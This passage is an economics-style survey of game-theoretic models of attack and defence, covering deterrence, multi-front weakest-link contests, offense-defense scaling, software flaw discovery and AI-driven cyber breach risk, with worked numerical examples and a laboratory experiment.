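Committing to a defence deters an attacker only if the attacker can see the defence before choosing its effort and knows that the defender cannot undo it. The defence must also last. A later paper by Grossman on territorial disputes considers how fortifications that decay or become obsolete affect whether states can settle peacefully. Fortifications can help make the promises not to attack in a peace treaty credible, which may be why states that settle a dispute rarely leave the new border undefended.

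In a contest without luck, a defender has more reason to deter attack completely, because a defence that falls short gives no protection against an attacker who can see it. Konrad shows that an incumbent who moves first makes an effort of kV − h, just enough to leave the rival with nothing to gain from attacking. If the two are equally efficient and the head start is worth half the prize, the incumbent's effort equals the other half and it keeps power for certain. If both choose their efforts at the same time, the incumbent has the same expected gain but loses 37.5% of the time.

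Konrad's example is Haiti, which had 22 rulers between 1843 and 1915, eleven of whom lasted less than a year. François Duvalier spent vast resources in his first five years in office fighting all possible opposition, and he and his family then ruled for more than 26 years. The case fits the model, but one long-lived dictatorship is not enough to show that early spending made it last.

A stronger incumbent does better still if it can wait. In Konrad's model, an incumbent with a head start and greater efficiency can beat any effort that a rival would find worth making. If the rival has to move first, it therefore makes no effort, and the incumbent keeps the prize without any effort of its own. Waiting also helps in the r = 1 contest, but less. With b = 3 and k = 1.5, a defender who builds first can expect to gain 50, and one who responds last can expect about 56. A strong defender with a reserve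 that can react in time may therefore gain little from building defences in advance.

### Security through a smaller prize

An incumbent can also discourage attack by keeping the prize small, like the dictators in Konrad's account who neglect roads and schools. Suppose an investment of x produces a prize worth 20√x, the rival is as efficient as the incumbent, and the incumbent's head start is 100. With no rival, the incumbent would invest 100 and get a prize of 200. With a rival, it invests only 25, which keeps the prize at 100, just low enough that a challenge is not worthwhile. If investment then becomes twice as productive, the incumbent cuts its investment to 6.25, because that now produces a prize of 100.

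An incumbent that is much more efficient than its rival but has only a small head start does better to invest more and fight, because keeping the prize small enough to avoid a challenge would mean giving up too much investment. The absence of attacks is therefore a poor measure of a defender's strength. In Konrad's model, an incumbent with no head start and an equally efficient rival invests nothing, and nobody attacks because there is nothing to win.

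Konrad compares two oil exporters as evidence. Saudi Arabia, with a long-established monarchy and a score of 6 on a 100-point index of ethnic and linguistic division, invested much of its oil income in infrastructure and education. Nigeria, which scored 87 and had 11 leaders between 1960 and 2000, did not. Konrad calls this evidence piecemeal, and the two countries differ in many other ways that could explain the difference in investment.

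### Attackers who change their method

All of these models let the attacker decide how hard to attack but not how. Dunne, García-Alonso and colleagues (2005), in *Managing asymmetric conflict*, study an incumbent whose past investments lock it into one way of fighting. The incumbent chooses its effort first. The challengers, whose own effort is fixed, see it and decide how far to depart from the methods it has prepared for. Both sides then choose whether to attack or defend. If the challengers attack and the incumbent only defends, the challengers win with probability

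(A + t)/(A + t + D)

where t measures how different their methods are. It works like a head start for the attacker.

The threat of a counterattack limits t. If both sides attack, the unfamiliar methods cancel out, but the war destroys more of the prize. The challengers therefore choose the largest t at which the incumbent would still rather defend. Suppose a defensive war leaves the winner 80% of the prize and an all-out war leaves a winning incumbent only 60%. Then t is a third of the two sides' combined effort, so it rises with the incumbent's effort. If the incumbent's effort is 90 and the challengers' is 10, the incumbent's chance of winning is 67.5% instead of 90%, and no amount of effort can raise it above 75%.

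If challengers can change methods, deterring them can take much more effort or even become impossible. When they receive 30% of the prize in peacetime, the incumbent can deter them with an effort of about 17 if they must fight conventionally, but needs 50 if they can change methods. When their peacetime share is only 10%, the incumbent needs 70 against a conventional attack, and no effort is enough against new methods. The challengers then always have at least a 25% chance of winning 80% of the prize, so attacking is worth at least 20% of the prize to them.

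More defence can make the incumbent less safe if challengers face a fixed cost to change methods. Suppose that cost is 12% of the prize and the challengers will attack in any case. If the incumbent's effort is 15, they fight conventionally and it wins 60% of the time. If its effort is 16, switching to new methods becomes worthwhile for them and its chance of winning drops to 46%. It would need an effort of 40 to get back to 60%.

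Dunne and colleagues give several examples of attackers who avoided the defender's strengths. As British counter-terrorism improved, the IRA moved from military targets in Northern Ireland to civilian targets in Britain, and then to the City of London. Intel and Microsoft displaced IBM, whose established customers and way of doing business had made it hard for the company to change. The Dupuy Institute describes a similar response in 1940, when the Germans bypassed the Maginot Line because its defences impressed them.

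These cases show that attackers do switch methods, but the size of the effect in the model depends on its assumptions that new methods always help the attacker and that the incumbent can never adapt. Dunne and colleagues report that their results still hold with a built-in defensive advantage only if it is not too large. They also cite a study by the political scientist Dan Reiter, which found that disputes were more likely to become wars when one state relied on manoeuvre and the other on attrition. This supports the link between different methods and war, but does not show that heavy defensive spending caused the difference in methods.

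A fixed defence is most useful when the attacker has no easy way around it, and can do harm when the attacker can change methods more easily than the defender can redirect its investment. Dunne and colleagues suggest that an incumbent could make switching harder, for example by controlling the spread of particular technologies. The incumbent might also save money by offering the challengers a larger share in peacetime, but only if they believed it would keep its promise.

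## When the attacker must win on every front

Some attackers must win several contests to succeed. A group trying to seize a state, for example, may need to control its army, police and broadcasters, and failing to control any one of them can end the attempt. The defender then has an advantage even if each contest, taken alone, is evenly matched.

### Independent fronts

Suppose there are n fronts, both sides make the same effort on each, and the result on one front has no effect on the others. An attacker who wins each front with probability p wins them all with probability p^n. If p is 75%, the attacker wins every front 42% of the time when there are three fronts and 6% of the time when there are ten.

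To win overall with probability s, the attacker needs a probability of s^(1/n) on each front. With r = 1, the required advantage is therefore

k = b × s^(1/n) / (1 − s^(1/n))

The table gives the results for b = 3.

| Fronts | Chance needed on each front to win half the time overall | k for a 50% chance overall | k for a 90% chance overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 79% | 11.5 | 84 |
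| 10 | 93% | 41.8 | 283 |
| 100 | 99.3% | 431 | 2,846 |

For an attacker of fixed capability, the chance of winning every front falls exponentially as fronts are added. At k = 3, the attacker wins a single front half the time but wins all of ten fronts only once in 1,024 attempts. The k it needs to keep the same overall chance of success grows only roughly in proportion to n. A strong attacker loses any given front with probability of about b/k, so its chance of losing at least one of n fronts is about nb/k when that number is small. Doubling both n and k therefore leaves the total risk about the same.

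The k needed for an even chance of winning on all n fronts grows roughly as n^(1/r), so it is proportional to n only when r = 1. Going from one front to ten raises it from 1.7 to 6.5 at r = 2, and from 9 to about 1,750 at r = 0.5. In Hirshleifer's difference form, k grows only with the logarithm of n. With c = 1, an effort of 1 by each side on every front, and no built-in advantage for the defender, the attacker needs k = 1 for one front, 3.6 for ten and 6.0 for a hundred.

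The table also assumes that the attacker can match the defender's effort on every front. If ten defenders each put in as much effort as the attacker has in total, the attacker can put only a tenth as much into each front, and the k needed for an even chance rises from 41.8 to 418.

Fronts may also differ in strength. If nine fronts have a weight of 3 and the tenth has a weight of 30, an attacker who spreads its effort evenly needs a k of about 75 for a 50% chance of winning them all. For a strong attacker, the small risks of losing on each front add up, so the sum of the weights matters more than the strength of the best-defended front.

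### When one front is enough

If the attacker needs to win on only one of ten fronts, a 6.7% chance on each gives it an even chance overall, and k = 0.215 is enough. Against the same ten defences, each with a weight of 3, an attacker that must win on every front needs to be about 40 times as capable as the defender for an even chance, while one that needs a single win can be about a fifth as capable.

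Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, use an IRA statement to illustrate a contest that the attacker can win on a single front. After its bomb in a Brighton hotel failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the IRA told the British government that it would have to be lucky every time, while the bombers needed to be lucky only once. Economists call the side that needs one success the "best-shot" player and the side that must win everywhere the "weakest-link" player. The second term comes from Hirshleifer's example of an island ringed by dikes, where the lowest dike determines how well the whole island is protected.

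Majority rule lies between the two. With equal efforts and b = 3, an attacker with k = 3 has an even chance of winning most of nine fronts, just as it would on a single front. For a 90% chance, it would need k = 27 on a single front but only k = 7 to win most of nine, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out across fronts. *Conflicts with Multiple Battlefields* (Kovenock and Roberson, 2010), a survey of this literature, likewise explains that adding fronts under majority rule reduces the noise in the overall contest. Several fronts therefore protect a weak defender only if the attacker needs to win nearly all of them.

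### What an all-fronts attacker will spend

An attacker who must win on every front has to spend resources on all of them. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study the reverse case, in which a defender must hold every front and the attacker needs to win only one. They find that when there are many fronts, the defender expects to gain nothing from the conflict, even with an advantage on each front, and sometimes surrenders without a fight. An attacker who must win on every front is in the same position as their defender.

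The reason for this result appears when we work out how much each side spends. Let r = 1, and let V_A and V_D be the attacker's and defender's stakes, meaning what winning is worth to each. One more unit of effort on a front raises the attacker's chance there by p(1 − p)/A. That helps only if the attacker also wins the other n − 1 fronts, which happens with probability p^(n−1). The attacker stops when another unit would add exactly 1 to its expected winnings, so on each front

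A = p^n × (1 − p) × V_A

The attacker's total spending is its expected prize, p^n × V_A, multiplied by n(1 − p), the average number of fronts it loses. The attacker therefore makes a profit only if it loses fewer than one front on average.

The defender's effort follows the same formula with V_D in place of V_A. The attacker's odds on each front are therefore kV_A/(bV_D), and it expects to lose fewer than one front only if

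k > b(n − 1) × V_D/V_A

*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* (Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta, 2018) gives this threshold for the case without k and b, and proves that the equilibrium is unique. Below the threshold, the attacker expects no gain. It attacks with probability k divided by the threshold, and otherwise makes no effort on any front. The table shows the equilibrium for ten fronts with b = 3 and equal stakes, where the threshold is 27.

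| k | How often the attacker attacks | How often it wins, counting the times it stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11% | 4% |
| 13.5 | 50% | 17% |
| 27 | 100% | 35% |
| 41.8 | 100% | 50% |
| 283 | 100% | 90% |

With equal stakes, both sides choose the same effort once k is above the threshold, so the values of k that give the attacker a 50% or 90% chance of winning match those in the earlier table. Below the threshold, the attacker does better than it would with equal efforts. At k = 3 it wins 4% of the time instead of 0.1%, because a defender who rarely expects an attack spends only about 4% of the prize's value across all ten fronts.

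On a single front at r = 1, neither side ever gives up entirely, so several fronts can deter an attacker whom one front would not. A higher stake for the defender also raises the threshold. If the defender has ten times as much at stake as the attacker, it rises from 27 to 270, and the attacker needs k = 418 for an even chance of winning. Deterrence is never complete, since an attacker below the threshold is indifferent between attacking and staying out, and the model predicts occasional attacks.

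Clark and Konrad (2006), in *Fragmented property rights and R&D competition*, apply the same logic to a product that requires several patents. One firm already owns some of them, and two firms compete for the remaining n. If the second firm wins even one, it can block production and bargain for half the profit, so the first firm must win all n to avoid sharing. When n is greater than two, the first firm competes with probability 1/(n − 1), or 1/4 when n = 5. It expects to end up with half the profit, the same as if it never competed.

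### When the greater effort always wins a front

The equilibrium changes if luck doesn't affect the outcome and the attacker wins a front whenever kA exceeds bD. In this auction version, which Kovenock and colleagues also describe, the defender, who needs only one front, picks one at random and puts all its effort there. The attacker, who needs every front, draws one random amount of effort and commits that same amount to each.

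In the r = 1 version, by contrast, the side that needs to win only one front spreads its effort equally across all of them. The first units of effort on any front improve its odds the most, and each front gives it a separate chance of success. In the auction version, its opponent commits the same effort to every front, so a smaller effort on a second front is wasted because it can succeed only if the larger one also does.

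In the auction version, an attacker who must win on every front needs k = bn × V_D/V_A for an even chance of success, and five times as much for a 90% chance. With ten fronts, b = 3 and equal stakes, the required k is 30 for an even chance and 150 for a 90% chance, compared with 41.8 and 283 at r = 1. In the auction version, the required k is n times what a single front would require. Paarporn and Marden report a parallel result for a related game in which each side has a fixed average budget. A defender who must hold n fronts does as well as it would on a single front against an opponent with n times the budget.

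In this version, a defender that needs to hold only one front must keep secret which front it has chosen. If the attacker knew where the defender had concentrated, it could send just enough force there and almost none elsewhere. In *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, Kovenock and Roberson (2017) justify their assumption of simultaneous moves with cases such as border patrols and computer networks, where defenders can hide their resources or move them at random. The assumption is much less realistic for a fixed wall.

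For contests between these extremes, several published results are unreliable. Hausken (2007), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, derived formulas for any r by finding the efforts at which neither side would gain from a small change. Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in a comment on that paper, showed that for much of the range these efforts are not an equilibrium, because one side would do better to make no effort. If the two sides are evenly matched on each front, the formulas can hold only when n × r is at most 2, so with ten fronts r could be no higher than 0.2. Hausken's argument that a side facing a loss would give up and let its opponent win with a token effort also fails, because the side that gave up could then return and outbid its opponent. At least one side must therefore choose its effort at random. Kovenock and Roberson list more than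 twenty later papers that rely on the same reasoning as Hausken's.

A similar limit applies to rules that treat both sides alike, such as majority rule. In *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players*, Fan, Kuang and Lu (2026) prove that if r is at most 2/(n + 1), both sides choose fixed efforts under every such rule, however unequal the sides are. With equal stakes, the rule then affects how hard they fight but not their odds on each front, which depend only on relative costs and r. *Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (2026) extends the analysis to higher values of r. With up to six fronts, there is exactly one equilibrium, in which at most one side chooses at random, between two levels of effort. An attacker that must win every front behaves in much the same way when it is below its threshold, choosing between a full attack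 and none.

### A laboratory test with four fronts

Kovenock and colleagues tested both versions on 96 Purdue University undergraduates. Each game had four targets. The defender had to win all four to earn a prize of 200, while the attacker needed only one to earn a prize of 40 or 80. In this report's terms, it was a one-front contest, and the defenders' behaviour is the evidence on how people act when they must win everywhere.

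Each student played 20 rounds with each of the two prizes, ten in each role, against a randomly chosen opponent each round. Players lost whatever they bid. In the model, a larger stake has the same effect as a lower cost of effort, so the attacker was in effect 5 or 2.5 times as capable as the defender. For four fronts at r = 1, the threshold for a profit is a capability ratio of 3. The table compares how often attackers won with the rates the equilibrium formulas imply.

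| Rule on each target | Opponent's prize | Predicted wins for the side needing all four | Actual wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery (r = 1) | 40 | 48% | 49% |
| Lottery (r = 1) | 80 | 26% | 32% |
| Auction | 40 | 60% | 67% |
| Auction | 80 | 31% | 32% |

Needing all four targets turned a fivefold advantage into an even contest under the lottery rule, almost exactly as predicted. The side that needed all four also gave up, bidding nothing on any target, about as often as predicted. It did so 12% of the time in the lottery version with the larger opposing prize, against a predicted 17%, and 30% of the time in the auction version, against a predicted 37.5%.

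The theory predicted the other side's behavior less well. In the lottery version, players who needed one target should have spread their bids evenly over all four. They bid on one target or none more than half the time, and covered all four only 24% of the time with the smaller prize and 32% with the larger. Kovenock and colleagues suggest that people naturally concentrate on the number of targets they need. This habit seems to have lowered their expected earnings. With the smaller prize, and with very large bids excluded, players who bid on a single target could expect to earn 3.8 per round, against 6.7 for those who covered all four. The gap almost disappears when the very large bids are included. In the auction version, where concentrating is the right strategy, players who needed one target did so more than 80% of the time.

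Both sides also overspent, by roughly 20% to 50% in the lottery version and 10% to 20% in the auction version. Because both did, the win rates stayed close to the predictions. The experiment supports the model's central claim about the disadvantage of having to win every front, but only for four identical targets whose results were independent by design.

### Fronts that fall together

Real fronts may share a supplier, a commander or a flaw in their software, so that whatever defeats one defeats the rest. Suppose that with probability c a single breakthrough settles every front, and that otherwise the fronts are independent. The attacker then wins with probability

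c × p + (1 − c) × p^n

With p = 0.75, ten fronts and c = 0.3, the attacker's chance of winning on all of them rises from 6% to 26%. The ten fronts then give about as much protection as four or five independent ones. The next table shows the k needed for an even chance when b = 3.

| Probability that one breakthrough settles everything (c) | k with 10 fronts | k with 100 fronts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.8 | 431 |
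| 0.3 | 25.6 | about 240 |
| 0.6 | 10.6 | 15 |

Once c is higher than the attacker's target probability, extra fronts can raise the required k only up to a limit. At c = 0.6, k = 15 gives at least an even chance against any number of fronts. Shared weaknesses help less if the attacker wants to be nearly certain of winning, because it must then also succeed when the fronts are independent. For a 90% chance against ten fronts, c = 0.3 lowers the required k only from 283 to 203.

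Hausken advises analysts to merge parts that depend heavily on each other until the remaining parts are roughly independent. Counting fronts without this step overstates the defender's protection. The attacker can also create dependence deliberately. If the greater effort always wins and the defender has spread its effort evenly, an attacker who picks one random amount of effort and commits it to every front wins either all of them or none. This suits an attacker who gains nothing unless it wins every front.

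Dependence between fronts can also favour the defender, if an attack on one front alerts the defender on the others. The attacker with k = 9 has a 75% chance on each of ten fronts. If the fall of the first front leads the defender to double its effort on the other nine, the attacker's chance on each of those drops to 60%, and its chance of winning all ten falls from 6% to 0.8%. An attacker who can strike every front at once avoids this problem.

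### Repeated attempts

An attacker that survives a failure may try again. Ten independent attempts at the whole campaign raise a 6% chance of success to 44%. An attacker that keeps the fronts it has already won needs far fewer attempts. With two tries at each front, it has a 94% chance of winning any one front and a 52% chance of winning all ten.

These figures assume that the attacker survives each failure and has fresh resources for each new attempt. If each failed campaign has a 50% chance of being the last, even an attacker willing to keep trying forever succeeds only 11% of the time.

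*Parallel systems under two sequential attacks with imperfect detection* (Levitin and Hausken, 2012) studies an attacker who must destroy every element of a system and can divide a limited budget between two attacks, but may not know which elements the first attack destroyed. To illustrate, suppose the attacker with a 75% chance on each of ten fronts splits its effort equally between two rounds, while the defences stay as they were. A single attack at full strength would win on all ten fronts 6% of the time. With half the effort, the attacker's chance on each front in the first round is 60%. If it cannot tell which fronts have fallen and attacks all ten again, it wins overall 17% of the time. If it can tell, it concentrates the rest of its budget on the remaining fronts and wins 43% of the time. Requiring the attacker to win on every front is therefore a much weaker defence against an attacker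 who can split its effort and see which fronts have fallen, unless the defenders rebuild or reinforce between rounds.

### Shortcuts and shared walls

Many systems combine both rules. An attacker may have to destroy all the backup generators at a power station, for example, but only one control room. In their 2017 paper, Kovenock and Roberson solve the auction version for any such combination. Their measure of the defender's exposure counts each front that would be enough on its own as 1, and each group of n fronts that the attacker must win together as 1/n. If E is the total, the k needed for an even chance is

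k = (b/E) × V_D/V_A

With b = 3 and equal stakes, if the attacker must win all ten fronts, the exposure is 0.1 and k = 30. Adding one equally well defended front that is enough on its own for the attacker to succeed raises the exposure to 1.1 and lowers k to 2.7, which removes nearly all the protection the other ten provided.

Kovenock and Roberson illustrate their model with a network of five parts, all of which the defender must keep working. Three of the parts have two targets each, and losing either target disables the part. The other two have five targets each and fail only if all five fall. The exposure is 6 + 2/5 = 6.4, so an even chance requires k = 0.47. Increasing the targets in each of the last two parts from five to fifty would barely reduce the exposure, to 6.04. When the attacker attacks, it goes for one of the six targets in the first three parts 94% of the time.

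In *Strategic defense and attack for reliability systems*, Hausken (2008) concludes that unlimited backups completely protect a chain of parts, however long, if every part has its own backups and they fail independently. How the defender arranges its backups also matters. Suppose a system needs two parts, the defender has two copies of each, and the attacker has an even chance of disabling each copy. If either copy of one part can work with either copy of the other, the attacker disables the system 44% of the time. If the defender instead builds two separate systems, each of which fails when it loses one part, the attacker disables both 56% of the time.

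A defender can also put a shared outer layer around all of its fronts. *Individual versus overarching protection against strategic attacks* studies how to divide a budget between such a layer and the separate elements inside it. The outer layer helps most when the attacker needs to win only one element. With ten elements, b = 3 and equal efforts, an outer layer as strong as each element cuts the success rate of an attacker with k = 3 from 99.9% to 50%. When the attacker must win all ten, the layer acts as an eleventh front and raises the k needed for an even chance only from 41.8 to 46.

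*Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) models a defender whose resources each protect against several types of attack. The attacker's best strategy is still to concentrate on one randomly chosen type, but the defender no longer needs a separate defence against each.

### Opening new fronts

The players may be able to choose the number of fronts. In *Asymmetric Conflicts with Endogenous Dimensionality* (Kovenock, Mauboussin and Roberson, 2010), two players can add battlefields before they fight. The game is a version of Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields and the larger force wins each one. The weaker player adds battlefields if the gap in resources is large enough, but the stronger player never does. More battlefields spread the stronger player's force more thinly, which gives the weaker player more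 chances to outnumber it on some of them.

A weak defender has even more to gain from an extra front if the attacker must win all of them. At r = 1, each new front the attacker must win raises the threshold for a profitable attack by b × V_D/V_A, or by 3 when b = 3 and the stakes are equal. This applies only if the new front is another obstacle rather than another way in. For example, a second headquarters that can take over if the first falls gives the attacker another front to win, but one that holds the same secrets as the first gives a spy another place to steal them.

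When one success is enough, a weak attacker benefits from having more fronts. If it can find 20 equally defended ways in instead of ten, the k it needs for an even chance falls from 0.215 to 0.106. If it must win on every front, it gains more by looking for a single route around the whole system, even a well-guarded one. With ten fronts at b = 3 and a bypass at b = 15, an attacker who puts equal effort into each front and the bypass needs a k of only about 12 for an even chance, compared with 41.8 without the bypass.

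## How the defender's advantage changes as both sides grow stronger

Under the ratio form, when both sides double their efforts, a weight on the defender's effort gives the same advantage as before, while a fixed head start matters less. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe a third pattern, in which growth on both sides first helps the attacker and then, beyond a certain level, helps the defender. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

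When an attacker can strike at many points but the number of points is limited, growth on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later. While defences are thin, a growing attacker finds more gaps to exploit. Once the defender can cover nearly every point, few gaps remain, however much the attacker spends.

New technology can have this effect even if budgets stay the same. Making both sides ten times as productive is equivalent to multiplying each side's effort by ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect such growth to become more important as conflict relies more on software and robots, because extra copies of a program cost little.

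### Holding a line

Their invasion model divides a border into N points where the attacker might try to break through. Each side can fit at most M units of force at one point, because crowded troops hamper each other and make an easier target for artillery. The defender does not know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force D evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker fills as many points as it can to the limit M and ignores the rest. Each defending unit cancels B attacking units, so the force that gets through a fully packed point is

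M − B × D/N

or zero if that is negative. The attacker's success is the total force that gets through. The table uses Garfinkel and Dafoe's example of 10 points, a limit of 1 unit per point and B = 2.

| Defender's force | Force that gets through if the attacker's force is equal | Attacking force needed to get 1 unit through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 5 |
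| 5 | 0 | No force is enough |

When each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole force to a point where the defender has only a tenth of a unit. When each side has five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to cancel the largest force the attacker can fit there. A larger army would not help the attacker, because the extra troops would have no room to fight.

The attacker can break through with better troops. If each attacking unit is worth k defending units, k must exceed B × D/(N × M), or D/5 in this example. This threshold rises with the defender's force until the defender has also filled every point. It then stays at 2 even if the defender adds more units, and no number of equally good attacking troops is enough to break through.

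Garfinkel and Dafoe trace the idea to the strategist Basil Liddell Hart, who argued in 1960 that a defender needs a minimum ratio of troops to space. A much more detailed model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, also predicts that growth on both sides helps the attacker when forces are small and the defender when they are large.

The Normandy landings of 1944 show both parts of the mechanism. The Allies deceived the Germans into spreading their forces over many possible landing sites, but still suffered heavy casualties. Congestion on Sword Beach suggests the Allies were close to the limit on how many troops they could concentrate in one place. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that with much larger forces on both sides, the Germans could have defended every site they considered plausible. If both forces had been much smaller, the Allies might not have landed enough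 troops to achieve their aims.

Their other example is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built along part of its eastern border. Germany's successful plan in 1940 relied on the line not covering the Belgian frontier, and historians' accounts suggest that cost was a major reason for the gap. A wall along a whole border is far more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because an attacker can go around the shorter one. Garfinkel and Dafoe infer that the defence might have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

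That inference assumes that France would have spent the extra money on closing the gap and Germany would have spent its share on more of the same forces. In Dunne and colleagues' model of attackers who change their methods, a stronger defence can instead lead the attacker to adopt methods the defender has not prepared for.

### Searching for software flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's other model concerns software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an outsider misuse a program. Both sides search a program that contains N flaws. Each unit of effort finds one flaw at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker benefits only from flaws that the defender has missed, which security researchers call zero days. The defender misses any given flaw with probability (N − D)/N, so the attacker can expect to have

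A × (N − D)/N

usable flaws, provided neither effort exceeds N. The table shows the results for 10 flaws.

| Flaws each side finds | Expected number that only the attacker has found | Attacker's effort needed to expect one | Attacker's chance of having at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.25 | 98% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 | 99.6% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 90% |

The expected number of flaws that the attacker has found and the defender has missed peaks when each side has found half of all the flaws. The last column shows that this peak matters less to an attacker who needs only one such flaw. If each side has found nine of the ten flaws, the attacker has a 90% chance of having found the one that the defender missed.

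Large programs make the defender's task harder. If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 900, the attacker can expect to find 90 that the defender missed. If each finds 990, the attacker can still expect about 10. Growth on both sides may favour the defender once each can find more than half the flaws, but the program is safe only when the defender has found almost all of them.

At low levels of effort, the model's results match the argument of security researcher Eric Rescorla that defenders gain little from looking for flaws because attackers are unlikely to find the same ones. A defender who has found 2 of 10 flaws removes only a fifth of the flaws the attacker finds, while one who has found 9 removes nine tenths.

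The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, which could happen if they use similar tools. If both find flaws in exactly the same order and make equal efforts, the attacker never finds a flaw that the defender has missed, however large those efforts are, and the phase that favours attack disappears.

Greater capability helps the attacker only up to a limit. Suppose the defender has found 5 of 10 flaws. An attacker with k = 2 who makes the same effort finds all 10 and can use the 5 that the defender missed, and a higher k adds nothing. But this assumes that both sides can find the same flaws. If the attacker can recognise kinds of flaws that the defender's tools cannot detect, those flaws stay open however much the defender spends.

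### When growth eventually favours the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together guarantee OD-scaling, although it can also occur without them. Each can fail.

- Local defence superiority means that an attack on a fully covered point achieves almost nothing. This fails if the attacker's capability exceeds the defender's local advantage, as it does when k is above 2 in the invasion example.
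- Defensive saturation means that a defender who invests enough can fully cover every point. This fails if defences interfere with each other, or if new points appear faster than the defender can cover them.
- Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to be well ahead of the defender at one or more points. This fails if both sides cover the same points, or if the defender can see an attack coming and reinforce in time.
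- Aggregative success means that a real success at one point makes the whole attack a real success, while near-failure everywhere makes it a near-failure overall. The first part fails in an all-fronts contest, or when an attacker needs several flaws at once, as in the Stuxnet attack on an Iranian nuclear facility, which exploited four. The second part fails if there are so many points that tiny losses at each add up.

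Missile defence probably fails the saturation condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at every incoming missile, each interceptor has a 50% chance of stopping its target, and a missile that gets through hits the ship 80% of the time. One missile in four gets past both interceptors. On average, 10 missiles therefore produce 2 hits and 100 produce 20, so growth on both sides only helps the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would have to block every path with interceptors, which would then get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think saturation is more plausible for swarms of defensive drones, because drones can coordinate, hover in one area and deal with several attackers in turn.

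Saturation also depends on what a defender can do about a gap it has found. A software company can usually fix a flaw permanently by changing the code, but a border guard may only be able to watch a gap, and can watch only so many at once. The next table compares a defender who closes every gap it finds with one who can watch only three gaps at a time and block anyone who tries to use them.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 10 | Usable by the attacker if the defender plugs them | Usable by the attacker if the defender watches three |
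|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 6.3 |

When both sides get better tools for finding weaknesses, the improvement eventually helps a defender who can fix them, but it keeps helping the attacker if the defender can only monitor them. The same organisation may be in both positions, since it can fix its software but can only warn and monitor staff who might fall for a convincing email.

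### When the attack wears down the defence

Bono models a defence that can lose effectiveness after the defender has deployed it. Let a and d be the amounts of AI that the attacker and the defender deploy, and let q be the probability of a breach if neither uses any. Then

Probability of a breach = q × g(a) / (q × g(a) + (1 − q) × (1 + e(a) × d × t))

The function g works like a capability multiplier, starting at 1 and rising with the attacker's AI. The term 1 + e(a) × d × t works like a defence weight. It grows with the defender's AI, d, and with t, the breadth of the threat signals that this AI can use, such as records of suspicious activity. The function e measures the effectiveness of each unit of the defender's AI, which falls as the attacker's AI adapts. Bono calls this loss the adversarial discount.

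Suppose q is 20% and the defender deploys enough AI to raise its weight from 1 to 4. The probability of a breach falls to 6%. If the attacker then deploys AI that doubles the strength of its attacks, the probability rises to 11%. If that AI also halves the effectiveness of the defender's AI, the defender's weight drops to 2.5 and the probability rises to 17%. This is still lower than the 33% the defender would face if only the attacker had AI.

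Bono's "arms race ratio" is the increase in breach probability from one more unit of attacking AI, divided by the decrease from one more unit of defensive AI. When the ratio is below 1, the extra unit of defence has the larger effect. The ratio rises as the defender deploys more AI, because each extra unit of defence then helps less and the attacker has more defences to wear down.

For example, suppose each unit of defensive AI initially adds 1 to the defender's weight, while each unit of attacking AI initially adds 50% to attack strength and removes 50% of defensive effectiveness. If neither side has AI and the defender alone then deploys three units, the ratio rises from 0.5 to 3.5, but the probability of a breach falls from 20% to 6%. A ratio above 1 therefore does not mean that the attacker is winning.

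If the defender chooses its investment optimally and keeps investing, the probability of a breach rises with the square root of g/e, the ratio of attack strength to defence effectiveness. If attackers' AI doubles the strength of attacks and halves the effectiveness of defences, a breach becomes twice as likely, even after the defender adjusts its investment.

The model also covers defenders with several attack surfaces, meaning separate parts of a system that an attacker could target. If a defender divides a fixed capacity for analysing signals among N surfaces, the initial arms race ratio is N times as high as for a single surface. Sharing signals reduces this disadvantage. If γ is the fraction of a signal's value that carries over from one surface to another, the initial ratio is higher than for a single surface by a factor of

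N / (1 + γ(N − 1))

For ten surfaces, this factor is 10 with no sharing, 3.6 at γ = 0.2, 1.8 at γ = 0.5 and 1 with full sharing. Full sharing cancels the attacker's gain from the number of surfaces. Partial sharing also helps greatly, because the factor never exceeds 1/γ.

This result concerns the effect of extra AI, but the total risk still grows with the number of surfaces. The defender with a weight of 4 has a 6% chance of being breached on one surface. With ten surfaces and no sharing, the weight on each falls to 1.3, and the attacker breaches at least one of them 83% of the time. Full sharing restores the weight of 4 on each surface, but the attacker still breaches at least one 45% of the time because it has ten chances.

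Bono treats the degree of sharing as given and does not include its cost. Bono argues that organisations are likely to share too little, because the signals one member contributes benefit everyone. Each organisation may also spend too much on its own defences, which partly divert attackers to someone else. This argument is an informal extension of the model, not a proven result.

Sharing can also lead attackers to switch to simpler, less powerful attacks, because a complex attack that touches many surfaces leaves more evidence for the defender to connect. Bono does not expect a highly motivated attacker, such as a state, to give up altogether.

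The two approaches differ mainly on whether a defence keeps working once in place. In the software-flaw model, a fixed flaw stays fixed, so the defender can eventually fix them all. In Bono's model, the attacker adapts, so the defender must keep responding. Defenders could use AI to attack their own systems and fix what they find, but Bono expects this to reduce the adversarial discount without removing it. This is because defenders must make each change without disrupting a working system, while attackers can adapt immediately.

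### Organisations that patch slowly

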